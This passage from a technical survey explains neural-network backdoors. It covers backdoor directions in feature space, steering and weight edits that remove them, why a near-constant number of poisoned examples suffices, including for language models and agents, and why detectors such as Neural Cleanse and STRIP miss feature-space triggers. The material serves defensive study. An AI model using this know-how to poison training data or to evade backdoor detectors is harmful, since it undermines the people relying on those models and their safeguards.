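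### Why the shift changes the label

Stack the head's weight vectors into a matrix W, with one row per class, and put the biases into a vector b. The scores for a clean image are Wh + b. If the trigger moves the features a distance s along d, they become

W(h + sd) + b = Wh + b + sWd

The last term, sWd, contains one number per class. It does not depend on h, so the trigger acts like a change to the head's biases. If Wd has a large entry for the target class and small entries for the others, the target's score rises and the other scores barely move.

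A toy network with two features, three classes and no biases shows the effect on the probabilities. Its weights are (1, 0) for "cat", (−1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for the target class. The direction d is (0, 1), so Wd is 0 for cat and dog and 1 for the target. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

| Image | Features | Cat score | Dog score | Target score | Target probability |
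|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | (4, 0.5) | 4 | −4 | 0.5 | 2.9% |
| Cat, shifted by 3 | (4, 3.5) | 4 | −4 | 3.5 | 37.7% |
| Cat, shifted by 6 | (4, 6.5) | 4 | −4 | 6.5 | 92.4% |
| Clean dog | (−4, 0.5) | −4 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.9% |
| Dog, shifted by 6 | (−4, 6.5) | −4 | 4 | 6.5 | 92.4% |

A shift of 3 leaves the label as "cat", but at 3.5 the target label overtakes it. The same shift moves both cats and dogs to the target label, even though they lie on opposite sides of this feature space, because it runs at right angles to the axis that separates them. The shifted features still contain the information about the animal, so subtracting 6 from the second feature restores the label "cat".

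In a real network, the sideways movement eₓ also affects the scores. Abad and colleagues expect it to have little effect on the target's score, because two unrelated vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. But training shapes both eₓ and the weights, so they may be related.

The algebra is exact only at the head. Earlier layers feed into non-linear functions, so the same step along a direction can affect two images differently, and only experiments can show what a direction does in those layers.

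### Moving clean images along the direction

Abad and colleagues tested their direction on a ResNet18 with a BadNets backdoor, trained on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the images poisoned. They took 100 clean images and measured how far the trigger moved each one's features. Then, without using the trigger, they moved each image's clean features along d by a fraction α of that distance:

h + αsd, where s = ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

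(The published formula omits s, although the surrounding text defines it.) With no movement, the average probability of the target class was about 7%. It reached about 90% at α = 0.6 and nearly 100% at α = 1, and stayed there up to α = 1.5. The probability varied widely between images from α = 0.3 to 0.7, but by α = 1 it was nearly 100% for all of them.

The rise followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which Abad and colleagues take as a sign that d matches the real mechanism. The shape alone is weak evidence, because softmax produces such a curve whenever one score rises steadily past the others, as in the toy example. The average direction also worked on all 100 individual images, which is more informative because, at α = 1, the moved features match the triggered image's features only if that image's shift lies entirely along d.

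The experiment covers a single attack with a plain white square, and the features come from the last layer before the head. Moving an image's features towards any class in that layer should make the class more likely, even in a network with no backdoor. Repeating the test with the direction from the average image to the average truck image would be a useful comparison.

### Steering a vision transformer

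Karayalçin and colleagues ran a broader set of tests on vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and turns each square into a vector called a token. An additional class token, which doesn't represent any square, gathers information from the others, and its final state goes to the head. In each of the network's stacked blocks, an attention layer moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Because all components share this total, one can add a vector along a direction and a later one can respond to it.

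The experiments used backdoored models from a public collection, each with 12 blocks. The averages cover the 33 models whose ASR was at least 90%. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet and four others. TrojanNN, like BadNets, uses a fixed patch. Input-Aware uses a generator network to make a new pattern for each image. SSBA adds faint noise that differs from image to image, and BPP slightly reduces the number of colour levels.

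Karayalçin and colleagues computed the average shift at every layer, once for the class token alone and once for all the tokens joined into one vector. They then steered the model by adding the shift to the activations of clean images or subtracting it from those of triggered ones. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) applies the same pair of interventions to language models. It treats suppression as a test of whether a feature is necessary for the backdoor and amplification as a test of whether it is sufficient.

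The summary figures come from steering each model at a single layer, the one with the largest rise over the previous layer in the combined success of adding and subtracting the direction. In the table, the "adding" columns give the share of clean images that the steered model put in the target class, and the "subtracting" columns give the share of triggered images that it labelled correctly.

| Models | ASR of the real trigger | Adding, class token | Adding, all tokens | Subtracting, class token | Subtracting, all tokens |
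|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (12) | 97.6% | 59.3% | 96.5% | 22.8% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (13) | 96.9% | 62.1% | 87.5% | 19.7% | 39.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (8) | 99.0% | 89.0% | 99.5% | 21.6% | 51.9% |
| All 33 | 97.7% | 67.6% | 93.7% | 21.3% | 53.8% |

Adding the all-token vector worked almost as well as the trigger. Subtracting it was less effective, closing nearly two thirds of the gap between the models' unsteered accuracy on triggered images (2.1%) and on clean images (82.8%). Karayalçin and colleagues did not tune the steering strength or steer at several layers, either of which might have improved the results.

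### Cutting the direction out of the weights

Steering changes the activations for one image at a time. Weight orthogonalisation changes the model permanently, so that its layers can no longer write along the direction at all. If r is the direction, scaled to length one, each weight matrix W becomes

W − r rᵀW

Here rᵀW measures how much of the matrix's output lies along r, and subtracting r times that amount removes that part of the output. With r = (0, 1), for example, a matrix that used to produce (4, 6) now produces (4, 0). Karayalçin and colleagues made this edit to the layer that creates the tokens and to the output matrices of every attention layer and MLP, which together write everything in the residual stream.

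The mean ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. By dataset, the mean ASR after the edit was 0.3% on CIFAR-10, 1.3% on Tiny ImageNet and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. The edited models labelled 64.7% of triggered images correctly. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap between this figure and clean accuracy to the trigger itself, which distorts the image.

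This is the strongest causal evidence for a backdoor direction in these models, but clean accuracy would barely change if the model could no longer recognise the target class. On a dataset with 100 classes, accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point. The ASR would fall to zero, because a model that never predicts the target class can't misclassify anything as the target.

The appendix gives a recall figure for each model, apparently the share of clean target-class images that the model still labels correctly. (On CIFAR-100 the figures are all whole percentages, which fits its 100 test images per class.) Recall fell from 90% to 0 in one TrojanNN model on CIFAR-100, and from 75% to 14% in a WaNet model. In those models, the edit removed most or all of the ability to recognise the target class along with the backdoor. Recall fell much less in other models. In an SSBA model on CIFAR-100,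 it fell from 89% to 74%. In a TrojanNN model on Tiny ImageNet, it fell only from 92% to 88%, while ASR fell from 99.8% to 0.8%. The backdoor in that model must have had a direction largely separate from the model's ordinary way of recognising the class.

### Patches and distributed triggers at different depths

The depth at which steering starts to work depends on the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues could activate the backdoor from the earliest layers by adding the all-token vector when the trigger was a fixed pattern, such as the BadNets patch, the TrojanNN patch or the Hello Kitty picture used for Blended. At that depth, attention has moved little information between squares of the image, so each token still holds its own piece of the trigger. A square with Hello Kitty's ear needs a different change from a square with her bow, and the all-token vector contains a separate change for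 each.

For WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, adding the all-token vector in the early layers produced a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the real trigger. These triggers alter each image differently, and a fixed vector can only reproduce the effects that are common across images.

Steering the class token shows when the network combines the evidence of a trigger. It had almost no effect in the early layers, and then the effect rose sharply over two or three layers. The rise came earlier for WaNet, SSBA and BPP than for the fixed patterns, and for SSBA it came around layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that a faint trigger spread over the whole image leaves the same kind of trace in every square, so the network can detect it in each token separately. To detect a patch or a large picture, the network has to detect different features in different places.

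They checked the pattern by training two other kinds of vision transformer, DeiT-S and Swin-S, on Tiny ImageNet. For BadNets, steering all the tokens worked from the first layers and steering the class token worked only in the last few. For WaNet, the all-token vector needed a few layers before it worked, and the class token responded from about the middle of the network. (Swin-S has no class token, so they used the average over all tokens instead.)

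Depth also matters in convolutional networks. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average shift at five depths and found that BadNets and Blended images were easiest to correct at the early depths, while Input-Aware images needed correction at the last one.

### How much of this is true of any network?

Any two sets of images have an average difference, so one could compute a direction for photographs with and without a hat, or for the BadNets patch in a network that had never seen it. When Abad and colleagues gave images with their triggers to unpoisoned networks, the networks predicted the target class about as often as expected by chance. Those networks had an average shift too, but it did not lead to the target class. The existence of d is therefore no evidence for the directional account. Evidence comes from adding or removing the direction and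 measuring what the model does.

A direction measured near the model's output may show only that the attack succeeded. The model assigns an image to the target class only if the image's features lie where that class's score is highest. The features of any group of images assigned to that class, for whatever reason, must therefore have moved towards it by the time they reach the head.

The usual geometry of trained classifiers makes this worse. Late in training, classifiers tend to show neural collapse, in which the features of each class gather tightly around their average and the head's weight vector for that class lines up with the average. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) found this collapse to be weaker in backdoored networks than in clean ones on at least one measure. Where neural collapse holds, any path from the other classes to the target class runs largely along the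 target's weight vector, so Wd will have a large entry for the target whether or not the network has a backdoor.

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) measured how close triggered images come to the target class in the layer before the head of a CIFAR-10 network. The averages of the nine other classes were 5.1 to 6.2 units from the target's average for clean images, and 1.1 to 1.8 units from it for triggered images. At that layer, the trigger moves images in nearly the same direction as the one towards the target class.

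A separate experiment by Karayalçin and colleagues helps to tell them apart. They made adversarial examples from clean images, without adding a trigger, and compared the resulting shift in the class token with the backdoor direction. In a BadNets model trained on CIFAR-100, the adversarial images that ended up in the target class had an average cosine of 0.05 with the backdoor direction at layer 6, about the same as images that ended up in other classes. At layer 11, the average was 0.29 for images that ended up in the target class and −0.02 for the others. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute most of this late similarity to the prediction itself, which is what we would expect if the objection were right.

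In a BPP model, by contrast, the adversarial images that reached the target class already had an average cosine of 0.80 at layer 6, compared with 0.23 for the rest. Halfway through the network, these images seem to have been pushing features along the backdoor's own direction. Abad and colleagues likewise found pixel patterns that are unlike the original trigger but push features along d.

Evidence from before the final layers should therefore count for more, but evidence from the very first layers is weak for a different reason. A vision transformer creates its tokens by applying a linear function to the pixels, so adding the average all-token shift at that point is nearly the same as pasting the trigger onto the image, which would be expected to activate the backdoor. The most convincing steering results come from the middle of the network, where changing the class token alone changes many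 labels.

Another experiment avoids the difficulty by leaving out the trigger. *APEX* (2026) added random noise to the activations of backdoored networks until little information about the image remained. The networks then predicted the target class in the vast majority of runs. The effect was stronger in deeper networks and only partial in DeiT, where the predictions spread out again at higher noise levels. This shows a bias towards the target class without using an average shift, but it doesn't show that the bias lies along one direction.

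Not every disturbance leads to the target class. When Abad and colleagues made adversarial examples that could end up in any wrong class, the target was among the least common results. For a network backdoored with WaNet on CIFAR-10, only about 1% of the examples were classified as the target. Such an attack crosses the nearest class boundary, which for most images is not the target's.

### A shared shift or a shared destination

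The distances in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* also show that the shift is not the same for every image, at least near the output. The trigger moved the average of the target class's images by 1.9 units. The average of one other class started 5.9 units from the target's clean average and finished 1.6 units from it, so it moved at least 4.3 units. Adding a constant vector would have moved both averages equally far. It would also have left the spread of each class unchanged, but the triggered images of each class had only 0.4 to 0.9 times the spread of the clean ones.

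In the toy network, suppose the trigger sends both the cat at (4, 0.5) and the dog at (−4, 0.5) to the same point, (0, 6.5). The cat moves by (−4, 6) and the dog by (4, 6). Their average shift is (0, 6), as before, and adding it to a clean cat still gives the target class a probability of 92.4%. But subtracting it from the shared point gives (0, 0.5), where cat and dog have the same score and the target's is slightly higher. The trigger has removed the difference between the two animals, and no fixed vector can restore it.

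A direction that is good at activating a backdoor can therefore be poor at undoing it. This may partly explain why, in the vision transformers, adding the class token's shift captured two thirds of the clean images, but subtracting it recovered only about a fifth of the labels. It also suggests that it is better to correct images early, before the network has discarded information about their content.

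In 2022, Wang and colleagues had already described a backdoor by where it puts the features of triggered images. They proposed that these features lie on a hyperplane, which here means that some features take fixed values while the rest can vary. This is the patch formula applied to features instead of pixels. In the toy network, such a trigger would set the second feature to 6.5 and leave the first unchanged.

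Setting a feature to a fixed value and adding a fixed amount to it have the same effect if all clean images start with about the same value. Abad and colleagues describe such a case, picturing the clean features of the non-target classes as a cloud that is thin along d and that the trigger moves as a whole. If the cloud is thin in this way, the two accounts differ only about the other features. A pure shift preserves those features, but they are lost if the trigger drives every image to one point.

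Triggers that change with the image fit a single direction less well, as the early-layer results for WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware show. But these triggers can still produce a common shift deeper in the network. In the vision transformers, removing one direction from the weights brought the attack success rate below 5% for every attack except Blended on CIFAR-100.

In one of those Blended models, the edit reduced the ASR only from 99.5% to 53.9%, and the edited model labelled just 22.8% of triggered images correctly. The trigger's form can't fully explain this, because the edit worked on CIFAR-10, where Blended used the same kind of picture. But it may contribute, since a picture that covers the whole image may give the network several cues, each with its own direction, so that removing one leaves the others.

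## Why does training learn such a direction from so few poisoned examples?

Steering experiments locate a backdoor direction in a trained network, but they don't explain why training produces it or why so few poisoned examples are enough. Tajalli and colleagues planted a patch backdoor by poisoning 150 of 50,000 images, and ShadowPrint needed as few as five.

### A near-constant number of documents

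Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Training data grew with model size, so the largest models had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

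The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest's. In fine-tuning, too, the ASR depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when Souly and colleagues raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) likewise found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for fine-tuning datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of one and eight billion parameters.

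Some backdoors need more poisoned examples. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned the pretraining data of models that later act as agents. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the trigger worked on 20% of prompts after all later training, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeded. At rates of 0.01% and below, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts.

### A model small enough to solve

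A training algorithm learns a trigger partly because it treats the trigger like any other useful cue. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without assumptions about the training data, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. The trigger predicts the target label in every poisoned example, so learning it reduces the training loss. But a rare cue reduces the loss only slightly, and a network that relies on it may make more errors on other examples.

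*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates this trade-off exactly for a single artificial neuron. The data consist of a source class and a target class, each a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points. The attacker takes a fraction π of the source class, adds the same trigger vector to each of those points, and relabels them as the target class. The source class is half of the data, so the poison rate is π/2.

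The calculation is easiest in "whitened" units, which measure every distance by how much the clean data of one class vary in that direction. Only two coordinates then matter. The coordinate s separates the classes, with the source class centred at s = S and the target class at s = −S. The coordinate t runs along the trigger. Clean points of both classes have an average t of 0, and the trigger adds A to it. (This assumes a trigger at right angles to the difference between the classes, so that it has no effect on a clean model.) The neuron computes

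f = w₁s + w₂t + (β/2)t² + c

and assigns a point to the source class if f is positive and to the target class if f is negative. Training chooses the weights that minimise the average squared difference between f and the correct label, which is +1 for the source class and −1 for the target.

The squared term is the neuron's only non-linear feature, and Seddik and Seddik compare two versions of it. With learned features, the neuron squares the coordinate t, as written above. With frozen features, it squares its input along a direction fixed before training. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to the trigger. For inputs with 784 pixels, the typical overlap is about 4% of the maximum. A feature at right angles to the trigger can't detect it, so training gives the feature a weight of zero and the neuron becomes a linear classifier.

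### Tilting a boundary or building a detector

Suppose S is 1.5, π is 0.01 and A is 5. The best possible classifier is then right on 93.3% of clean data, and the attacker has altered 0.5% of the training set. For a triggered point at the centre of its cloud (s = 1.5, t = 5), Seddik and Seddik's exact formulas for the trained weights give the following scores.

| Part of the score | Frozen features | Learned features |
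|---|---|---|
| Class signal, w₁s | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Linear trigger term, w₂t | −0.19 | −0.08 |
| Squared trigger term, (β/2)t² | 0 | −0.89 |
| Constant, c | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.49 | −0.25 |

With frozen features, the poison only tilts the boundary between the classes, so the trigger lowers a point's score but leaves it in the source class. When the features are learned, the squared term outweighs the class signal and the trigger moves the point to the target class.

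The squared term can be this strong because it hardly affects clean points. Their t is usually between −2 and 2, so the term lowers their scores by only 0.035 on average, and the constant nearly cancels that. If training instead increased the linear weight w₂ enough to move the triggered point, ordinary variation in t would disturb the scores of the clean points too, which make up 99.5% of the data.

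The contrast can be put in numbers by asking how far the trigger moves each feature, compared with how much the feature varies among clean points. The trigger moves t by A standard deviations, or 5 in this case. It moves t² by A²/√2 standard deviations, or about 18. Let x be the poison rate times the square of this number:

x = πA²/2 with frozen features, and x = πA⁴/4 with learned features

When the poison is rare and the trigger strong, both versions of the neuron obey the same law,

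ASR = Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · x/(1 + x))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Without poison, x is 0 and the formula gives 6.7%, the clean model's ordinary error rate. In the example, x is 0.125 with frozen features and about 1.56 with learned ones, which gives an ASR of 14% and 77%.

These figures are approximate. Keeping only the terms proportional to π gives attack success rates of 13% without the learned feature and 87% with it, while the exact weights give 14% and 68%. The law overstates the learned-feature result because it ignores the noise in the squared term. A triggered point with a t of 4 instead of 5 has a t² of 16 instead of 25, and the detector often misses it. Even with the exact weights, learning the feature makes the attack nearly five times as successful.

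The law also implies that an attacker who uses less poison needs a stronger trigger. Keeping the same ASR means keeping x the same. With frozen features, πA² must then stay constant, so the necessary trigger strength is proportional to π^(−1/2). With learned features, πA⁴ must stay constant, so it is proportional to π^(−1/4). If the attacker cuts the poison by a factor of 100, the trigger has to be 10 times stronger with frozen features but only about 3.2 times stronger with learned ones. For example, an ASR of 90% with S at 1.5 requires a displacement of about 25 with frozen features and 6 with learned ones when π is 1%, and about 251 and 19 when π is 0.01%.

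Feature learning doesn't raise the highest ASR that a very strong trigger can reach. When S is 1.5, the ASR approaches 98.5% in both cases as x grows, because x/(1 + x) approaches 1. The attack still fails on some triggered points because ordinary noise along s puts them far enough inside the source class.

### Why clean accuracy barely moves

The poisoned examples make the target label slightly more common, so the trained boundary moves a little into the source class. In the worked case, the source class loses about 0.28 percentage points of accuracy and the target class gains about the same. A clean classifier's best boundary lies where the two classes are equally dense, so a small move loses about as many correct classifications in one class as it gains in the other. The net loss in accuracy is proportional to π² rather than π, and in the worked case it is roughly a tenth of a percentage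 point, far too small for a defender to notice.

This argument also applies to models larger than a single neuron. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves a similar result for any model whose loss is smooth around a well-defined minimum. A little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to the poison rate. Because the loss on clean data is flat at its minimum, it rises only with the square of that amount.

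Their own experiments, however, did not follow the squared law. When they pretrained language models on corrupted text, the loss of quality on clean text grew as a non-integer power of the poison rate, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. They used more poison than a backdoor attack would and didn't measure attack success. There is therefore good evidence that poisoning has a negligible effect on clean performance in small classifiers, but the squared law may not hold for large language models.

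### Which directions are cheap

An attacker pays for a trigger in raw units, such as pixel values, while the laws use whitened ones. If the attacker adds a vector of length α along the direction v, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean data within a class, then

A = αT, where T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The inverse of Σ makes T large in directions where clean data vary little, so a faint trigger in such a direction counts as a strong one. Seddik and Seddik write in their commentary that a weaker trigger is enough along directions where the data already vary a lot, but this contradicts their formula.

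Earlier theory supports the formula. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) proved that for Gaussian data and a trigger of fixed length, the best direction is the one in which clean data vary least. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger in that direction works however faint it is. Their result assumes that the poisoned share stays fixed as the dataset grows. They left open the case where that share shrinks towards zero, which Seddik and Seddik address.

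Low variance also fits Abad and colleagues' proposal that clean features form a cloud that is thin along the backdoor direction. Even a modest shift along that direction would then move a triggered image well outside the range of clean ones.

### Tests on image data

Seddik and Seddik tested the laws on pairs of classes from three image datasets: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For each pair, they estimated the class averages and the covariance, then placed the trigger along the direction of greatest variance, which by their formula is the hardest for the attacker. They varied π from 1% to 36% and searched for the trigger strength that gave an ASR of 60% or 90%. The fitted powers were close to −1/4 with learned features and −1/2 with frozen ones on all three datasets and on synthetic data.

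This is a weaker test than the dataset names suggest, because the neuron trained on 10,000 points drawn from Gaussians fitted to the images, not on the images themselves. The experiment confirms that the formulas hold for data with realistic averages and covariances, but it doesn't test the effect of image properties that a Gaussian can't represent.

The table below gives their results for π = 1% and a raw trigger strength of 1.

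| Dataset | ASR, learned features | ASR, frozen features | Clean accuracy, learned | Clean accuracy, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 15% | 97% | 85% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95% | 7% | 97% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53% | 33% | 71% | 66% |

The differences in ASR are large, but the theory can't account for all of the gap. It predicts the same clean accuracy for both versions, yet on MNIST their clean accuracies were 12 points apart, so the two models evidently differed in more than their response to the trigger. Seddik and Seddik also trained a neural network with frozen and with learned features. At every poison fraction, a weaker trigger was enough when the features were learned.

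A more important simplification is that the neuron in the main calculation doesn't learn its feature direction. Seddik and Seddik set it to the ideal direction, which overlaps with the trigger as much as possible. To see whether training would find that direction, they trained all the weights together on synthetic data with π at 10%. The learned direction had 95% of the maximum overlap when the trigger displacement was 4, and 64% when it was 16. The resulting ASR was within three percentage points of the best that any direction could give.

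The less demanding law applies even with partial overlap, provided the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of its maximum, where π is the fraction of training data that is poisoned. When π is 10%, this threshold is about 56%, so an overlap of 64% is only slightly above it. When π is 0.01%, the threshold falls to 10%, but no learned overlaps were reported for poison that rare.

### How much of the constant count this explains

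Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a mechanism for what Souly and colleagues observed, but it explains only part of it. If the number of poisoned documents stays constant as the dataset grows, the poisoned fraction shrinks, and under both laws a smaller fraction requires a stronger trigger. The fraction fell by a factor of about 22 between Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models. To compensate, the trigger would have had to become 2.2 times stronger under the learned-feature law, or 4.7 times stronger under the frozen-feature law. But Souly and colleagues used the same kind of trigger throughout and saw no loss of effectiveness.

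Something else must explain the difference. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, but the single neuron has no equivalent of model size. They also suspect that the number of successive updates on poisoned data matters, because in their smaller experiments the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each training batch contained more of them. The theory can't capture any such effect, because it has no training steps and directly calculates the weights that minimise the loss over an unlimited supply of data.

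The choice of loss may also affect the powers. Squared loss penalises a score of −3 for a point labelled −1 as heavily as it penalises a score of +1, even though −3 is on the correct side of the boundary. Classifiers and language models usually train with cross-entropy, which does not penalise a score for being too far on the correct side. It is an open question whether the power of −1/4 still holds with cross-entropy, or in a network with many layers.

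### Warps and styles

The theory assumes that the trigger adds the same vector to every input. A warp or a sunset style changes each picture's pixels differently, so the laws don't apply at the pixel level. They could apply approximately at a deeper layer, with features in place of pixels and A measuring the shift that triggered images have in common. But the network first has to learn to turn the warp into a common shift, and the single-neuron model doesn't include that step.

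That step seems to require more poisoned examples. Abad and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the data, as Nguyen and Tran had, but did not change the training procedure. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet18 reached an ASR of 97% with a BadNets patch and only 60% with WaNet. The model's explanation of why a few poisoned examples are enough is therefore more convincing for patches and fixed noise patterns than for warps.

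The reasoning about standard deviations may carry over better. When several cues accompany the target label, training should favour the one that stands out most from ordinary variation in the clean data. This would explain why networks first learned the pixel artefacts of WaNet's warp and the purple tint of the sunset style. Wang, Kundu and colleagues also found that, relative to their normal spread, WaNet changes low-variance dimensions more than BadNets does.

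The squared feature complicates the idea of a backdoor as a direction because it responds to large values of t with either sign. In the worked case, a point moved by −5 instead of 5 gets a score of −0.09, so the neuron assigns it to the target class even though no training example was moved that way. With frozen features, the same move makes the point look more like the source class. If real networks contain detectors like this one, a trigger could push some images one way along the axis and others the opposite way. The shifts would then cancel in the average, and a method that relies on the average shift would miss the backdoor.

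## Why do detectors built for pixel patches miss these triggers?

Every backdoor detector relies on assumptions about the backdoor. The best-known detectors date from 2018 and 2019, when most known triggers were patches or other fixed patterns, and their assumptions suit those triggers. A feature-space trigger usually violates one of these assumptions but not others, so an attack that evades one detector may be easy to catch with another.

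### A small patch for one class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Making a clean network classify every image as a truck requires a large change to the images. If the network has a backdoor with trucks as its target class, pasting the trigger onto any image is enough. The smallest change that sends all images to the target class is therefore no larger than the trigger, and attackers have a reason to keep triggers small.

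The defender has the network and some correctly labelled images, but doesn't know the trigger or the target class. For each class c in turn, the defender searches for a mask m and a pattern p that minimise

L((1 − m)x + m p, c), summed over the images x, + λ‖m‖₁

The loss pushes the patched images into class c. The mask's size, ‖m‖₁, is the sum of its entries, so the last term favours a small patch, and λ sets the balance. This kind of search is called trigger inversion, and it is still a standard test. For example, *Poison-then-Hide* (November 2026), an attack paper, uses nearly the same objective, with an extra term that favours smooth masks.

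The search can find a mask for every class, because a large enough patch can turn any picture into anything. What matters is whether one mask is unusually small. The defender takes the median mask size and then the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the anomaly index as

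|smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation. An index above 2 counts as a backdoor.

Suppose the masks for a ten-class network have sizes 12, 58, 61, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75, 79 and 83. The median is 68 and the MAD is 7, so the index for the smallest mask is 56 / (1.4826 × 7), or about 5.4, and Neural Cleanse flags that class. If the trigger covers the whole picture, the target class might need a mask of 55 instead of 12. The median and the MAD stay the same, but the index falls to about 1.3 and Neural Cleanse doesn't flag the class.

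*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* states that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. That probability doesn't follow from the threshold. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the average. If the mask sizes of clean networks were independent and followed such a distribution, about one clean ten-class network in five would have at least one mask that small.

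*Pick your Poison* (2023) found that Neural Cleanse can also miss the kind of patch it was designed to find, because its search can get stuck at a poor solution. The search can also find a pattern that works as a trigger for a class nobody attacked. In one CIFAR-10 network, the recovered "trigger" for the airplane class looked like an airplane.

### Triggers with no small mask

Wang, Mei and colleagues say trigger inversion fails on style changes because it assumes that triggers are static patterns in the input. A sunset style changes each picture differently, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it. The search may still find a patch that makes the model predict the target class, but there is no reason to expect it to be small.

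Cheng and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on nine networks with their sunset backdoor, DFST. The anomaly indices ranged from 1.31 on ImageNet to 1.92 on German traffic signs, so Neural Cleanse flagged none of the networks. But the highest index was just below the threshold, and the results don't include indices for clean networks, so they don't show whether a lower threshold could have separated backdoored networks from clean ones.

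They also tried ABS, a scanner that raises the activation of single neurons to see whether the label changes, then uses the suspicious neurons to guide its search for a trigger. ABS caught five of the nine networks before detoxification (retraining that stops a network from relying on simple cues) and none afterwards. For those five networks, the sunset style alone did not prevent detection, and the attacker also needed detoxification.

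A third scanner, ULP, learns a set of test patterns from clean and backdoored networks. Cheng and colleagues trained it on 500 of each from the TrojAI programme. It reached 95% training accuracy but missed all three DFST networks they tested. Its training set contained no DFST networks, because making enough of them would have taken too many resources. ULP therefore didn't generalise to this attack, but it might do better if it were trained on DFST networks.

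DEFEAT adds the same faint noise to every image, so there is a shared pattern for Neural Cleanse to find. But the noise covers the whole image, so the mask can't be small. In tests on ResNet34, Zhao and colleagues found an anomaly index below 2 for DEFEAT on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On the ImageNet subset, the index was about 3.84 for a BadNets patch and 2.27 for SIG, which lays faint stripes over the image. For those two attacks, Neural Cleanse recovered patterns that resembled the real triggers. For DEFEAT, it recovered a pattern with no obvious structure that looked much like the one from a clean network.

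Zhong and colleagues designed a tiny trigger that changes different pixels in each image, so no single pattern can reproduce it. Their networks had an anomaly index below 2 on both traffic signs and CelebA. The networks can also carry a separate trigger for every class. Neural Cleanse looks for outliers on the assumption that most classes are free of backdoors, so it finds none when every class has one.

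Zhong and colleagues also tested a detector that checks the image itself for unusual frequencies. On traffic signs, its accuracy was 96.0% for a BadNets patch, 94.8% for SSBA and 49.7% for their own trigger, which is no better than guessing. When they removed the term in their objective that limits the number of changed pixels, the detector's accuracy rose above 90%. So the detector missed their trigger because the trigger changed so few pixels, and the penalty on the features contributed little or nothing.

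### A trigger that survives blending

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, proposed checking inputs as they arrive instead of searching the model for a trigger. The defender makes several copies of an incoming image, lays a different picture over each one, and looks at how uncertain the network becomes. The uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

averaged over the copies. A clean cat blended with a ship might get probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three classes, which gives an entropy of 1.49 bits. If the cat carries a sticker that still works under the ship, the target class might get 0.98 and two others 0.01 each, for an entropy of 0.16 bits. An unusually low entropy therefore suggests a trigger.

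STRIP blends the input with other images, so it works only if the trigger overrides whatever else is in the blended picture. A small opaque patch often does, but a slight warp probably won't, because the overlaid picture adds unwarped edges and WaNet trains the network to respond only to one exact warp. Blending also weakens faint noise. When Zhao and colleagues ran STRIP on DEFEAT, the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped almost completely on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

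A trigger can evade STRIP without being designed around the features. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) set STRIP to reject 10% of clean CIFAR-10 images. It then rejected every image with a BadNets patch, but only 14.3% of images with the faint, image-wide Blend trigger.

An attacker can also make a patch harder for STRIP to catch by weakening it, but the attack then succeeds less often. With two strong patches on each image, Qi and colleagues measured an ASR of 97.5%, and STRIP caught 99% of the images. Fainter patches lowered the ASR to 59.7% and the share caught to 35%. With a single patch, the ASR was 25.6% and STRIP caught 5.3% of the images.

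### A separate cluster in feature space

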